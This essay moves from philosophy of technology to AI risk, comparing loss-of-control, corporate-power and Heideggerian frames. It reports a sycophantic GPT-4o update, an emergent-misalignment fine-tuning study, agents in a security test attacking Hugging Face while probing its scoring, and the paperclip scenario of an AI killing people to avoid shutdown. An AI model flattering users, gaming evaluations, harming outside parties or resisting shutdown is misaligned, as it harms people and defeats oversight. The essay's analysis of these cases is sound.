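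But Winner mostly has in mind the politics of the bomb's owners, and the people in the target city face a worse harm. His category also includes some harmless technologies. He discusses the old argument that a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew, which would make an ordinary ferry inherently political too. To account for the bomb's worst harm, we have to extend his idea from politics to injury, because a nuclear weapon's power to kill a city's people is at least as much a part of its design as its need for a chain of command.

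Philosophers also have to decide how broadly to define each kind of technology. "Nuclear technology" includes both warheads and the radioactive tracers that doctors use to find tumours, so it is far too broad for judging harm. Perrow's critics similarly objected that he treated whole industries as uniform. For judging harm, it is probably best to group technologies that hurt people in the same way.

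Another advantage of claims about particular technologies is that historians can correct them. Winner's most famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He reported that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and black people who relied on them. Later scholars pointed out that the parkways were closed to commercial traffic, including buses, whatever the height of the bridges. Whether or not they are right about Moses's motives, everyone can see what evidence would matter, whereas it is much less clear what evidence would count against enframing.

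In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), the philosopher Yuk Hui argues that there are several technics, not one, because each culture connects its tools with its own picture of the cosmos and of the good life. He calls this connection a cosmotechnics. If he is right, Heidegger mistook the path from Greece to modern Europe for the history of technology itself. This is a serious objection to the claim that technology has a single essence, but it distinguishes cultural traditions more than kinds of harm. China tested its first atom bomb in 1964, and Chinese cosmology would not have changed how the bomb harmed people.

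### What case studies take for granted

Robert Scharff, who argued with Ihde for years, asked in the title of a 2012 article whether empirical studies of technology suffer from "too much concreteness". Li and Hu quote an earlier version of his worry, in which he says we may enjoy our information technologies and analyse them as concretely as we like, provided we also notice the atmosphere in which we do so. That atmosphere, he says, encourages us to define knowledge as information processing and to reduce intelligence to a large memory and the fast handling of symbols.

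Suppose a school tests a homework program by measuring how quickly pupils find correct answers, and the program does well. If the teachers already think that knowing something means being able to retrieve it, they won't notice the pupils who can find every answer but can't explain any of them. They will use the same measure on the next program and miss the same loss. Testing more programs this way won't reveal the mistake, because all the tests rest on the same assumption. Scharff is right that philosophers should look for assumptions like this. Still, this one is fairly specific to knowledge, and the school could check for the loss by asking pupils to explain their answers.

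Zwier, Blok and Lemmens make a more ambitious argument. Postphenomenologists claim to describe technologies more adequately than Heidegger did. But they also say that people only ever reach things through some mediation, and they reject any appeal to what reality is like in itself, so they need another standard for calling their description better. Zwier and his colleagues think that standard is ultimately usefulness. Ihde calls Heidegger's analysis "useless" because it could not discriminate between playing an instrument and manipulating genes, and Verbeek recommends his own theory partly for its value to designers. But judging everything by its usefulness is what Heidegger called enframing, so Ihde and Verbeek are practising enframing even though they dismiss the idea.

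The question about standards is a good one, but accuracy is a simpler answer to it than usefulness. Borgmann suggests that Verbeek could drop his more radical claims about how subjects and objects constitute each other, and settle for realism, without weakening his criticisms or proposals. Whether parents feel pressed to decide after a scan is a matter of fact, and an account of ultrasound is better if it gets that fact right.

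The charge about enframing is weaker. People can want a theory to be useful without seeing everything only as a resource, just as blood bank staff can store blood and still see donors as people. Ihde also complained that the analysis couldn't discriminate between technologies, and pointing out that he cares about usefulness doesn't remove that defect. Zwier and his colleagues say they don't mean enframing as a term of abuse and don't dispute the value of the case studies.

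Li and Hu try to reconcile the two sides. They note that the dispute had largely become an argument for and against modernity. When Heidegger's defenders cited a passage in which he praised a piece of modern technology, Feenberg answered that one instance doesn't prove a rule, while Thomson thought one was enough. Li and Hu propose that both sides want a free relation to technology. They argue that people always understand things within a "horizon", but that no horizon is final, so people can choose another. On this reading, those who study particular technologies are exercising this freedom, and Heidegger has no reason to object.

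Li and Hu's main example is a student who uses AI to outline an essay. When the page stops loading, his attention turns from the screen to the keyboard and the Wi-Fi. If he learned at that moment that he had a fatal illness, the essay might stop mattering to him. The example shows that what stands out for a person can change suddenly. But he doesn't choose the change in either case, and Li and Hu quote Heidegger's statement that unconcealment, the openness in which things appear, is never a human handiwork. Their claim that people are always free to choose their horizon therefore seems too strong. It also doesn't help distinguish harms, since a new horizon may be better or worse than the old one. Li and Hu do report that philosophers are returning to general questions about technology, partly because of interest in the Anthropocene, a proposed name for a period in which humans alter the whole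 planet.

### Harms that add up

Ultrasound has an effect that no study of a single scan would find. In several Asian countries, parents who wanted a son used it to learn the sex of the fetus and aborted girls. In the early 2000s China recorded nearly 120 boys born for every 100 girls, when about 105 is usual. The imbalance became visible only when demographers counted births across the country, since an observer in one clinic would have seen just a couple making a decision.

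Climate change is a more extreme case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the world by about 0.45°C. An ordinary American car might emit 70 tonnes over its lifetime, warming the world by about thirty trillionths of a degree, which nobody could ever detect. Yet humanity emits around 40 billion tonnes a year from all sources, enough to add nearly a fiftieth of a degree annually.

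A postphenomenologist studying the car could describe how the driver feels its width as if it were part of her body, and how it changes her idea of what is near. The study might mention the exhaust, but it would give no reason to treat it as more than a detail. The comparative account of harm has a similar difficulty. If this driver had taken the bus all her life, hardly anyone would have been noticeably better off, so her driving seems to harm hardly anyone. The account can identify the harm if we compare the actual world with one in which nobody burned fossil fuels, but then it concerns what people have done together, using millions of different machines.

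In his review, Borgmann asks what effect all our devices have together, and whether we might need something like Heidegger's comprehensive characterisation to capture it. Zwier and his colleagues take up Heidegger's picture of nature as a gigantic petrol station and suggest that the station is now leaking. They think case studies show how devices help form the meaningful worlds people live in, but not how the earth supports those worlds or how its disturbance could break them up. They want philosophers to ask whether the problem is only about polluting and green devices, or also about how the earth appears to us. They offer this as a sketch for future research.

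They are right that philosophers who examine one device after another can miss what matters most about those devices, but it doesn't follow that enframing is the concept they need. A wind farm with batteries unlocks energy, stores it and distributes it on demand, so it fits Heidegger's description of modern technology very well. A coal fire in a cottage fits it less well, but releases far more carbon dioxide for the same amount of heat. Anyone who wants to slow global warming should prefer the wind farm, and needs the concept of cumulative emissions to see why. That concept covers cars, cement works and power stations, and we can use it to compare how much each contributes.

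Harms that add up also differ from one another. By the 1970s refrigerators and spray cans contained gases called chlorofluorocarbons. A philosopher watching a family use its refrigerator could have learned about shopping and meals, but not about what the gases did to the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had studied the gases rather than the appliances, warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Relatively few companies made the gases, and they were able to develop substitutes, so governments could agree in 1987 to phase the gases out without people giving up their refrigerators. Carbon dioxide comes from the fuels that still supply most of the world's energy, so a similar agreement with a handful of manufacturers could not deal with it.

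## Is artificial intelligence one kind of thing?

The name "artificial intelligence" covers spam filters, chess programs, software that ranks job applicants, chatbots, and systems that help a missile find its target. Anyone who says that AI has one characteristic danger assumes that these are alike in some way that matters for harm. That likeness is much less clear than in the case of carbon dioxide, where one measure of emissions can cover both cars and cement works because they emit the same gas.

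### Improving the calculation

Heideggerians can treat artificial intelligence as one kind of thing because they think enframing prevails throughout modern technology. *A Game of Dice* (2019) applies the idea to programs that make art. Heidegger hoped that art might free people from enframing, but on this reading the programs extract beauty from nature as a power plant extracts energy. The artist who runs such a program only orders stock from it and risks becoming a mere tool.

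In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, goes into much more technical detail. He calls his reading an "interpretive mapping" and doesn't claim that neural networks have anything like human existence. His main example is the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. To interpret one token, it scores how relevant the others are. Shakeri compares this scoring with challenging-forth, because the transformer extracts relevance from the other tokens by calculation. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24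 and 0.09.

One token can therefore gain weight only if others lose it, and every kind of significance must be expressed as a quantity on the same scale. Shakeri compares this with the "publicness" of *das Man* ("the They"), Heidegger's name for the anonymous public whose average standards people follow.

He finds the same pattern in training, when engineers adjust a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. If the loss is the average squared error, the best prediction is the mean. Suppose half of a hospital's patients go home after two days and the other half after ten. The network will predict six days, which is wrong for all of them.

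Researchers have ways to deal with this. Some networks can represent both groups of patients, and others estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Engineers can also add a fairness condition, so that training minimises the network's loss while keeping the gap between two groups below a set limit. Shakeri considers these advances valuable, but he argues that they only improve calculation and don't address whether calculation is the right approach to the problem. Under the fairness condition, for example, justice becomes one more quantity to trade against accuracy.

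This argument applies equally to a spam filter and a weapons system. Engineers could use the same loss function to train a program that separates junk mail from letters and one that separates tanks from buses. Even if they gave both programs better estimates of uncertainty, on Shakeri's view both would remain within enframing for the same reason. Yet killing the passengers on a bus by mistake is a far worse harm than hiding a wedding invitation.

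Shakeri gives three examples of harm: a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients, a policing program that keeps sending officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and a recommendation program that promotes outrage because outrage gets clicks. He accepts that engineers can explain all three by badly chosen objectives, but he thinks the deeper problem is that the programs lack Care (*Sorge*), Heidegger's term for the way things matter to a being that faces death. Without Care, he argues, they can't ask whether they should be optimising at all.

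But a spam filter can't ask this either, and nobody needs it to. So a lack of Care can't explain why the medical program is harmful and the filter is harmless. The hospital's decision to minimise costs is a much better explanation, and it also shows who could fix the problem.

Shakeri has one principle that does separate the two programs. He holds that any decision with irreversible consequences requires a human being who can suffer from being wrong. This would let the filter work alone and require a person to approve each missile strike. The principle is sensible, but it depends on whether people can undo the damage, which we can't determine from the concept of enframing. It is also a weak safeguard for the people on the bus, because an officer who approves a strike from another continent may feel guilty for years but won't suffer what they suffer.

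His account also changes little when the technology does. Dreyfus criticised an earlier kind of AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules. Shakeri concedes that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve and that modern networks learn from data, but he still finds enframing in both kinds of AI. The change matters for harm, though, because an engineer could point to the rule that made an old spam filter block a message, whereas the reasons for a network's decision may lie in millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Shakeri's description of this opacity is one of the most useful parts of his paper, and it distinguishes one kind of AI from another.

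### The law of the horse

Lawyers have argued in more practical terms about whether a technology is one kind of thing. Their dispute began with the internet, at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace at the University of Chicago.

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the federal judge Frank Easterbrook doubted that a conference on cyberspace law had a subject. He recalled that a former dean of the law school had been proud that it offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases deal with horse sales, races, veterinary care or people kicked by horses, but a course that collected them would be shallow. A student would learn more about the kicks from the general law of injuries, and more about the sales from the law of commerce. Easterbrook advised lawyers to develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks. He added that whatever he knew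 about cyberspace would be out of date in five years, if not five months.

Easterbrook's approach treats a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person as a case of defamation, and a driverless car that hits a cyclist as a road accident. This sorts harms far better than enframing does, because it groups them by the wrong suffered. But it may miss a problem that arises from how a technology works and appears in several areas of law at once.

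In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) defended cyberlaw by describing problems that were harder to detect online than in a shop. A boy who wants to buy pornography in a shop can't easily hide his age, even in disguise, but a website at the time couldn't tell him from an adult. A customer would notice a shop assistant following her and writing down everything she looked at, but she wouldn't notice a website doing so. In both cases, the same laws and manners could produce a different result online because of how programmers had built the website.

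Lessig concluded that law, social norms, markets and architecture constrain what people do. On the internet, the architecture is code. He thought lawyers had paid too little attention to architecture in general, and that cyberspace was a good place to learn about it.

Lessig didn't think cyberspace had an essence. "Cyberspace has no nature", he wrote, since programmers could change its design and governments could push them to. In a note he allowed that the existing design did have a nature, and said he meant only that other designs were possible. So a technology may deserve study as a single subject because of how people have built it so far. Heidegger also thought essences were historical, but he denied that people could redesign enframing, whereas Lessig argued that they could redesign the internet.

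### What is distinctive about robots

Calo and Balkin took up the argument two decades later. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo, a law professor, asks how robots will affect the law. He begins with their "essential qualities", by which he means the characteristics that distinguish a technology from earlier ones and from its own components. He defines a robot as an artificial system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, and he derives legal problems from three qualities.

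| Quality | What it means | A legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Software can now injure people physically | Courts have usually protected software makers from liability when a program fails |
| Emergence | Robots do useful and harmful things that nobody predicted | Negligence depends on whether someone could have foreseen the injury |
| Social valence | People respond to robots as if they were alive | Soldiers have risked their lives to rescue robots, but the law doesn't compensate people who get hurt saving their possessions |

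Calo considers a new technology exceptional only if lawmakers have to change laws or institutions systematically to preserve the existing balance of values. Radio was exceptional in this sense because it led the United States to create a new federal commission.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, admires Calo's account but rejects its talk of essential qualities. He thinks that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it and fight over it, and that both keep changing. Thirty years before the paper, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet seemed to be essentially about sending anonymous messages freely across borders, but by 1999 people were worrying about filtering and surveillance.

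Balkin's best argument concerns physical injury. Calo treats the capacity to injure as part of what a robot is, but Balkin replies that this capacity stands out to lawyers because courts and Congress had already limited liability for the economic losses that software causes. Under different laws, a robot that broke an arm might have seemed no more novel than a program that emptied a bank account. Balkin also notes that a trading program can cause a market catastrophe without touching anyone. He fears that lawyers who look for essential qualities will neglect the variety of harms, since algorithms can "threaten, entertain, copy, defame, defraud, warn, console, or seduce".

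Calo and Balkin disagree less than it seems, because by "essential" Calo means little more than "distinctive". They differ mainly over whether lawyers can identify a technology's important qualities before people have settled on how to use it. Later events support Balkin's view. Calo wrote that a technology is not a robot if it merely provides information in an intelligible form, though he treated the boundary as a matter of degree. Many of the largest legal disputes over AI since then have been about programs that produce text and pictures. *The New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. Social valence has proved very important, but largely because of chatbots, which have no bodies. Balkin had expected something like this, noting that people may think a robot is alive because it moves and an AI system is alive because it speaks.

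Balkin has his own general idea, the substitution effect, in which people let robots and AI systems stand in for human beings or animals, but only in some ways and for some purposes. A government might send robots to war to avoid losing soldiers, and a care home might buy its residents a robotic cat. This idea unifies more cases than physical injury does, and it also helps tell them apart, because anyone who uses it has to ask who is substituting what for whom, and why. In the war, the people at risk include civilians whom the government may find it easier to kill. In the care home, they are residents who may miss having a real cat or a visitor.

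### One word for every vehicle

Calo and Balkin assume that robots and AI systems exist, but Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, questions the category. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) asks how people who disagree fiercely about AI came to agree that it is a thing. She argues that their disagreements strengthen this assumption. An optimist who says that AI will cure cancer and a pessimist who says that it will end civilisation both talk as if it were one agent with a future. Suchman thinks that this stable picture also helps to attract investment. She accepts that many techniques using large amounts of data and computing power are called AI, but she wants people to look more closely at where these techniques are, what they do and whose politics they serve.

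The term "AI" attracts money. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The term can also obscure the people behind a technology or a decision. *Creating certainty where there is none* finds that influential technology commentators attribute agency to AI, obscure the people who develop it, and suggest that it affects everyone equally. Someone who says that AI took a translator's job, for instance, leaves out the publisher who decided to stop paying her.

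These are good reasons to be careful with the term, but they don't settle whether the things it covers have something important in common. Investors in the 1840s speculated recklessly on railways, even though railways were a definite kind of thing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more direct argument in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bicycles and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without realising that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When engineers improve rockets, newspapers report that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask dealers when the faster ones will arrive.

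Narayanan and Kapoor think that people mistakenly treat different kinds of AI as one technology. Generative AI produces text and pictures, and it has improved very quickly. Predictive AI estimates what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and they argue that it often works badly and may never work well. A court that buys a prediction program because chatbots are impressive is treating progress in generative AI as evidence that predictive AI works.

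Comparing "AI" to "vehicle" is a good objection to discussing the safety of "AI" without saying which kind, but it doesn't show that broad words are useless. A ferry company can sensibly limit the number of vehicles on board, because cars and trucks both take up space and add weight. The comparison also depends on vehicles being as different as bicycles and rockets. If every vehicle had the same engine from the same factory, people would be right to ask whether vehicles were safe.

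### One model behind many uses

Some kinds of AI have come closer to being one kind of thing. Until a few years ago, engineers usually built one program to filter spam, another to translate and another to answer customers. Companies now do all three with general-purpose models, which they train once and then adapt or instruct. The European Union's AI Act defines these models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Anyone who defends treating AI as one thing can therefore point to a model that many products share. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that products built on such a model may inherit its defects.

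This has since happened on a large scale. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most of ChatGPT's 500 million or so weekly users were talking to. The new version flattered people. It was liable to praise a foolish business plan, encourage someone's anger or agree with a delusion, so the same fault affected unrelated requests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. One company had caused the fault in all these conversations and could remove it from all of them.

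An experiment suggests why a language model's fault in one subject may spread to others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the retrained model's answers were malicious or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples presented the insecure code as material for a computer security class. Bad training data would make an ordinary spam filter worse at filtering spam, but it could not make the filter give dangerous medical advice.

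Models from different companies may share faults too. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Two employers who use different models may therefore wrongly reject the same applicant.

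This evidence supports treating AI as one thing much more firmly than enframing does, because researchers can test it. They can find out which products use a given model and whether a fault in one also appears in the others. They can also find out where the unity stops. A chess program, a camera that recognises number plates and a missile's guidance system may have no connection with GPT-4o. Even the flattering update didn't reach every product built on the model, because customers who had chosen an older, fixed version kept it.

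Balkin's account of software also complicates the idea of a common cause. He describes robots and AI systems as layers of hardware and software that many people add to, and he expects driverless cars to receive updates without their owners' knowledge. The company that trains a general-purpose model supplies only some of the layers. Another company may add instructions, connect the model to a database and sell the result to a hospital, which decides how closely its staff should check the answers. If a patient is harmed, the fault may lie in the model or in anything built on top of it.

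A single defect can cause different kinds of harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The airlines and hospitals needed the same computer repair, but a stranded passenger needed a hotel and a patient needed a new date for surgery.

General-purpose models have also made the spam filter and the weapons system more alike, since the same model could sort a family's email and summarise reports for officers choosing targets. By July 2025 the US Department of Defense had agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also offer chatbots to the public. A model that tended to misread sarcasm might do so in both jobs. The family could check the junk folder for a missing message, but the officers might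 not discover the mistake until after the strike.

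## What would a single frame for AI risk hide, and what would it show?

A single frame for AI risk treats every harm from AI as a form of one underlying problem. It might be right even if AI isn't one kind of thing, because very different programs can do harm for the same reason. Three frames are popular: people losing control of AI systems, a few companies gaining too much power through them, and enframing. Each sounds plausible when its supporters choose the examples, so it is fairer to choose the examples before applying the frames.

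### Five harms

| Harm | Cause | Victims | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by hiring software | A rule the employer set, or a pattern learned from data | Applicants, who seldom know why they failed | Experiments with CVs, legal claims | Testing, compensation, human review |
| Sexual images made without consent | A person with a photograph and a cheap tool | Mostly women and girls | The images themselves | Bans, safeguards, removal |
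| Agents acting outside their authorised scope | Weak containment of systems trained to score well | Outside companies and their users | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Containment, monitoring, pauses in training |
| Help with biological weapons | A would-be killer, and a model that fills gaps in his knowledge | Potentially anyone | One randomised trial with older models | Refusals by models, screening of orders for materials |
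| Lost entry-level work | Employers who hire fewer beginners, for disputed reasons | People in their early twenties | Payroll records | Training, financial support |

Hiring software sometimes discriminates because someone programmed it to. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Other programs learn a bias that nobody chose. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington reported in 2024 that when language models ranked CVs that differed only in the name, they favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons. An employer can delete a rule, but can find a learned bias only by testing for it. Applicants can't run that test, and often don't know that a program rejected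 them.

A program can be working as designed when it makes sexual images of people without their consent, as when someone uploads a photograph of a classmate and it generates a nude image of her. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, contributed to millions of these images, and a German think tank counted fifty European parliamentarians among the people affected.

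The European Union's ban on such systems has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that companies sell for this purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Deliberate use is also illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times's *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to research reported in UA.News's *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. It will probably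 do less about anonymous websites outside the EU.

The third harm involves agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July 2026, during a test of their computer security skills, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers and had no part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported that month.

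The evidence about biological weapons is much thinner, though the harm could be far greater. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, to do laboratory work with help from either the internet or language models. Of the 153, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the model group. The models gave no detectable advantage on this main measure, but with so few successes the trial can't rule out a modest one. It also doesn't show what newer models could do, or what a trained biologist could do with them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

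The main evidence on entry-level work comes from American payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement of workers. Economists dispute the cause. Employers may be giving beginners' tasks to AI, but technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who points out that employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Both findings could be true if firms keep hiring experienced people but take on fewer beginners.

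### Three frames

| Frame | Explains best | Misdescribes | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents acting outside their scope | Harms in which the program obeys its user | Containment, limits on training |
| Corporate power | Costs that AI companies pass on to others | Harms by individuals with free tools | Competition law, taxes, open models |
| Enframing | What people lose when first jobs disappear | Harms that depend on consent or on an intention to kill | A change in how people understand technology |

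People who worry about loss of control fear that a very capable AI system will pursue a goal its makers never intended, and that nobody will be able to stop it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off, and because their bodies contain material for paperclips. It needs no malice to do this, since staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal.

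The Hugging Face incident fits this frame well. The agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for, in pursuit of a goal that was harmless in itself. Better containment and a pause in training are sensible responses.

The "loss of control" frame misdescribes sexual images and biological weapons, though, because the harm there comes from programs that obey their users. A boy who uses a program to make a fake nude image of a classmate has complete control of it, and so would a terrorist whose chatbot answered every question. Their victims would be safer if the program refused. Developers have often lost control of how people use their models, so the frame could be extended to these cases, but "loss of control" could then mean either that a system disobeys its user or that its developer can't prevent misuse. Training a system to follow instructions more reliably reduces disobedience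 but may make misuse worse.

A pause in training also does nothing for an applicant whom an existing program has rejected. That program may be much older than any chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, looked at about fifty kinds of software that predict individuals' behavior and found that most use decades-old statistical techniques. A pause would not close an undressing site that already has a working model, either. It might save some entry-level jobs by delaying better models, but employers are still finding uses for the models they already have.

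The corporate-power frame starts with the companies that own the most powerful models. They profit from releasing AI quickly, while others bear much of the harm, as Hugging Face did. The frame also fits Grok's part in the spread of sexual images. But ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes experts who say that many tools for making harmful fake content are cheap or free, require no technical skill and leave the user anonymous. Breaking up a large company would not stop a student from using one of these tools. The European Commission is also relying on large companies to help. On the ban's first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. Questioning hundreds of small firms would have been harder.

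Open-weight models, which people can download, modify and run on their own computers, weaken the largest companies' hold on the market, so someone who worries mainly about corporate power may want everyone to have them. But users can remove their safeguards, and a developer who discovers that such a model gives dangerous help with biology can't recall the copies.

In hiring, the power that hurts an applicant is usually the employer's. iTutorGroup didn't need a dominant position in AI to turn away older teachers. But the frame can show what an investigation of one employer would miss. If most employers in a field buy the same screening program, an applicant it wrongly rejects has almost nowhere else to apply. More competition between suppliers could help her, as long as their programs don't all make the same mistakes.

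A Heideggerian would say that all five harms come from enframing, or treating people and things as resources. This fits sexual images surprisingly well, because the person who makes the image does treat a woman's photograph as material to process. But a studio that retouches an actress's photograph for a poster, with her agreement, also treats it as material. We need the concept of consent to explain why the EU's ban doesn't cover legal nudity, and enframing doesn't supply it. Enframing also explains very little about biological weapons, since a vaccine laboratory probably orders, stores and processes dangerous germs far more systematically than a terrorist would.

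Enframing is more helpful for understanding entry-level work. A firm that counts only this year's output will see a beginner as an expensive way to get a report that a program could write. It may overlook that people also use a first job to learn a trade and find out what they are good at. Feenberg could make the same point with his notion of vocation, and economists have a simpler explanation for part of it, since a firm that trains a beginner may lose her to a competitor. But payroll records don't show what the lost jobs would have meant to the people who didn't get them, and neither of the other frames gives a reason to find out.

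Heideggerians favour some version of a free relation to technology as the remedy. A manager who took this seriously might keep hiring beginners. But an applicant with a discrimination claim needs evidence and a court. Even if every manager adopted the new attitude tomorrow, it would come too late for her.

### Restricting access or building resilience

Choosing the wrong frame can leave some victims without help, and it can also increase harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a remedy suited to one danger can make another worse. They contrast nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation includes export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models. Resilience includes better computer security, early warning systems, a free press and wider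 access to AI for defenders.

If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, it makes sense for governments to let only a few organisations build the most powerful systems and to watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this danger speculative. They expect AI to be a normal technology, as electricity is, with effects that may transform society but take decades to spread. The dangers they take most seriously come from people and organisations that use AI, including terrorists, governments that undermine democracy, and companies whose ordinary business practices increase inequality. Concentrating AI in a few hands would give some of them more power.

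They also think it would make accidents and attacks worse. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, as computer worms spread through machines running Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would have less access to the models they need to study. And because the knowledge and computing power needed for training keep getting easier to obtain, governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to keep the restrictions in place.

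Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that open models, which they favour for resilience, could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if their view of the future is wrong. Because each approach could undermine the other, they doubt that governments can simply compromise between the two. They recommend starting with measures that would help on either view, such as whistleblower protection, and being cautious about the rest.

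Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to biological weapons. A terrorist who has instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that sell genetic material can screen orders whether the instructions came from AI or a library. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

Much of this is convincing, but the conflict is less general than it first appears. It is sharpest where the same ability is useful to both attackers and defenders, as with a model that finds weaknesses in software. Nobody needs an undressing app to defend people against undressing apps, so the EU's ban restricts access without weakening anyone's defences. Resilience is also a poor remedy for this harm. Schools can support a girl whose classmates have seen a fake picture of her, but it would have been much better if nobody had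 been able to make the picture.

Screening orders for genetic material also restricts access, so the disagreement about biology is partly about where to put the barrier. A society can have two barriers, with developers training their models to refuse a narrow range of dangerous questions and suppliers checking who is buying what. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that refusals are often easy to get round, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a shop or a fraudster will send it. But that example works because persuasive emails are usually harmless, and some questions about dangerous germs have far fewer innocent uses.

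Restrictions can also allow time to build resilience. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, though they think open models follow the best closed ones within months. A few months could be enough to repair the most serious weaknesses in hospital software, if someone pays for the repairs. They explain that resilience has progressed slowly in the United States because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the federal government is bad at. This explanation weakens their case, because a remedy that depends on a competent government is less attractive where the government lacks that competence.

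The July incident also bears on their reasons for not worrying much about loss of control. They argue that a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail in minor settings before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would soon be sent back to be fixed. Events partly followed this pattern, since OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test and OpenAI responded by pausing training. But the test, which should have been a minor setting, harmed an outside company.

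The choice of frame also settles the remedy less firmly than the dispute suggests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects their view of AI as merely a new tool. But it concedes that their policies may be correct, because strong defences are even more important if the technology is abnormal.

### What the harms have in common

Competition between developers contributes to several AI harms, so critics of single frames can go too far in separating them. A company that spends three extra months on containing its agents, or on stopping its image generator from undressing people, may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such races to the bottom in the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries. The companies saved money by neglecting safety while workers and customers were harmed, and the races ended when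 regulation made the companies pay for the harm.

They still think each industry needs its own rules. A crash involving a self-driving car is easy to trace to its maker, and Cruise, which was less cautious than its rival Waymo, lost its permit and fell behind. With social media, researchers still argue about what harm the recommendation programs do, so companies face few consequences for neglecting it. Hiring software is more like social media. Applicants can't tell an unfair rejection from a fair one, so a careless supplier's reputation may never suffer.

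Competition between developers explains much less about the lost entry-level jobs. If AI is responsible for the losses, the important competition is between employers trying to cut costs, and it would continue even if one careful company supplied all the AI.

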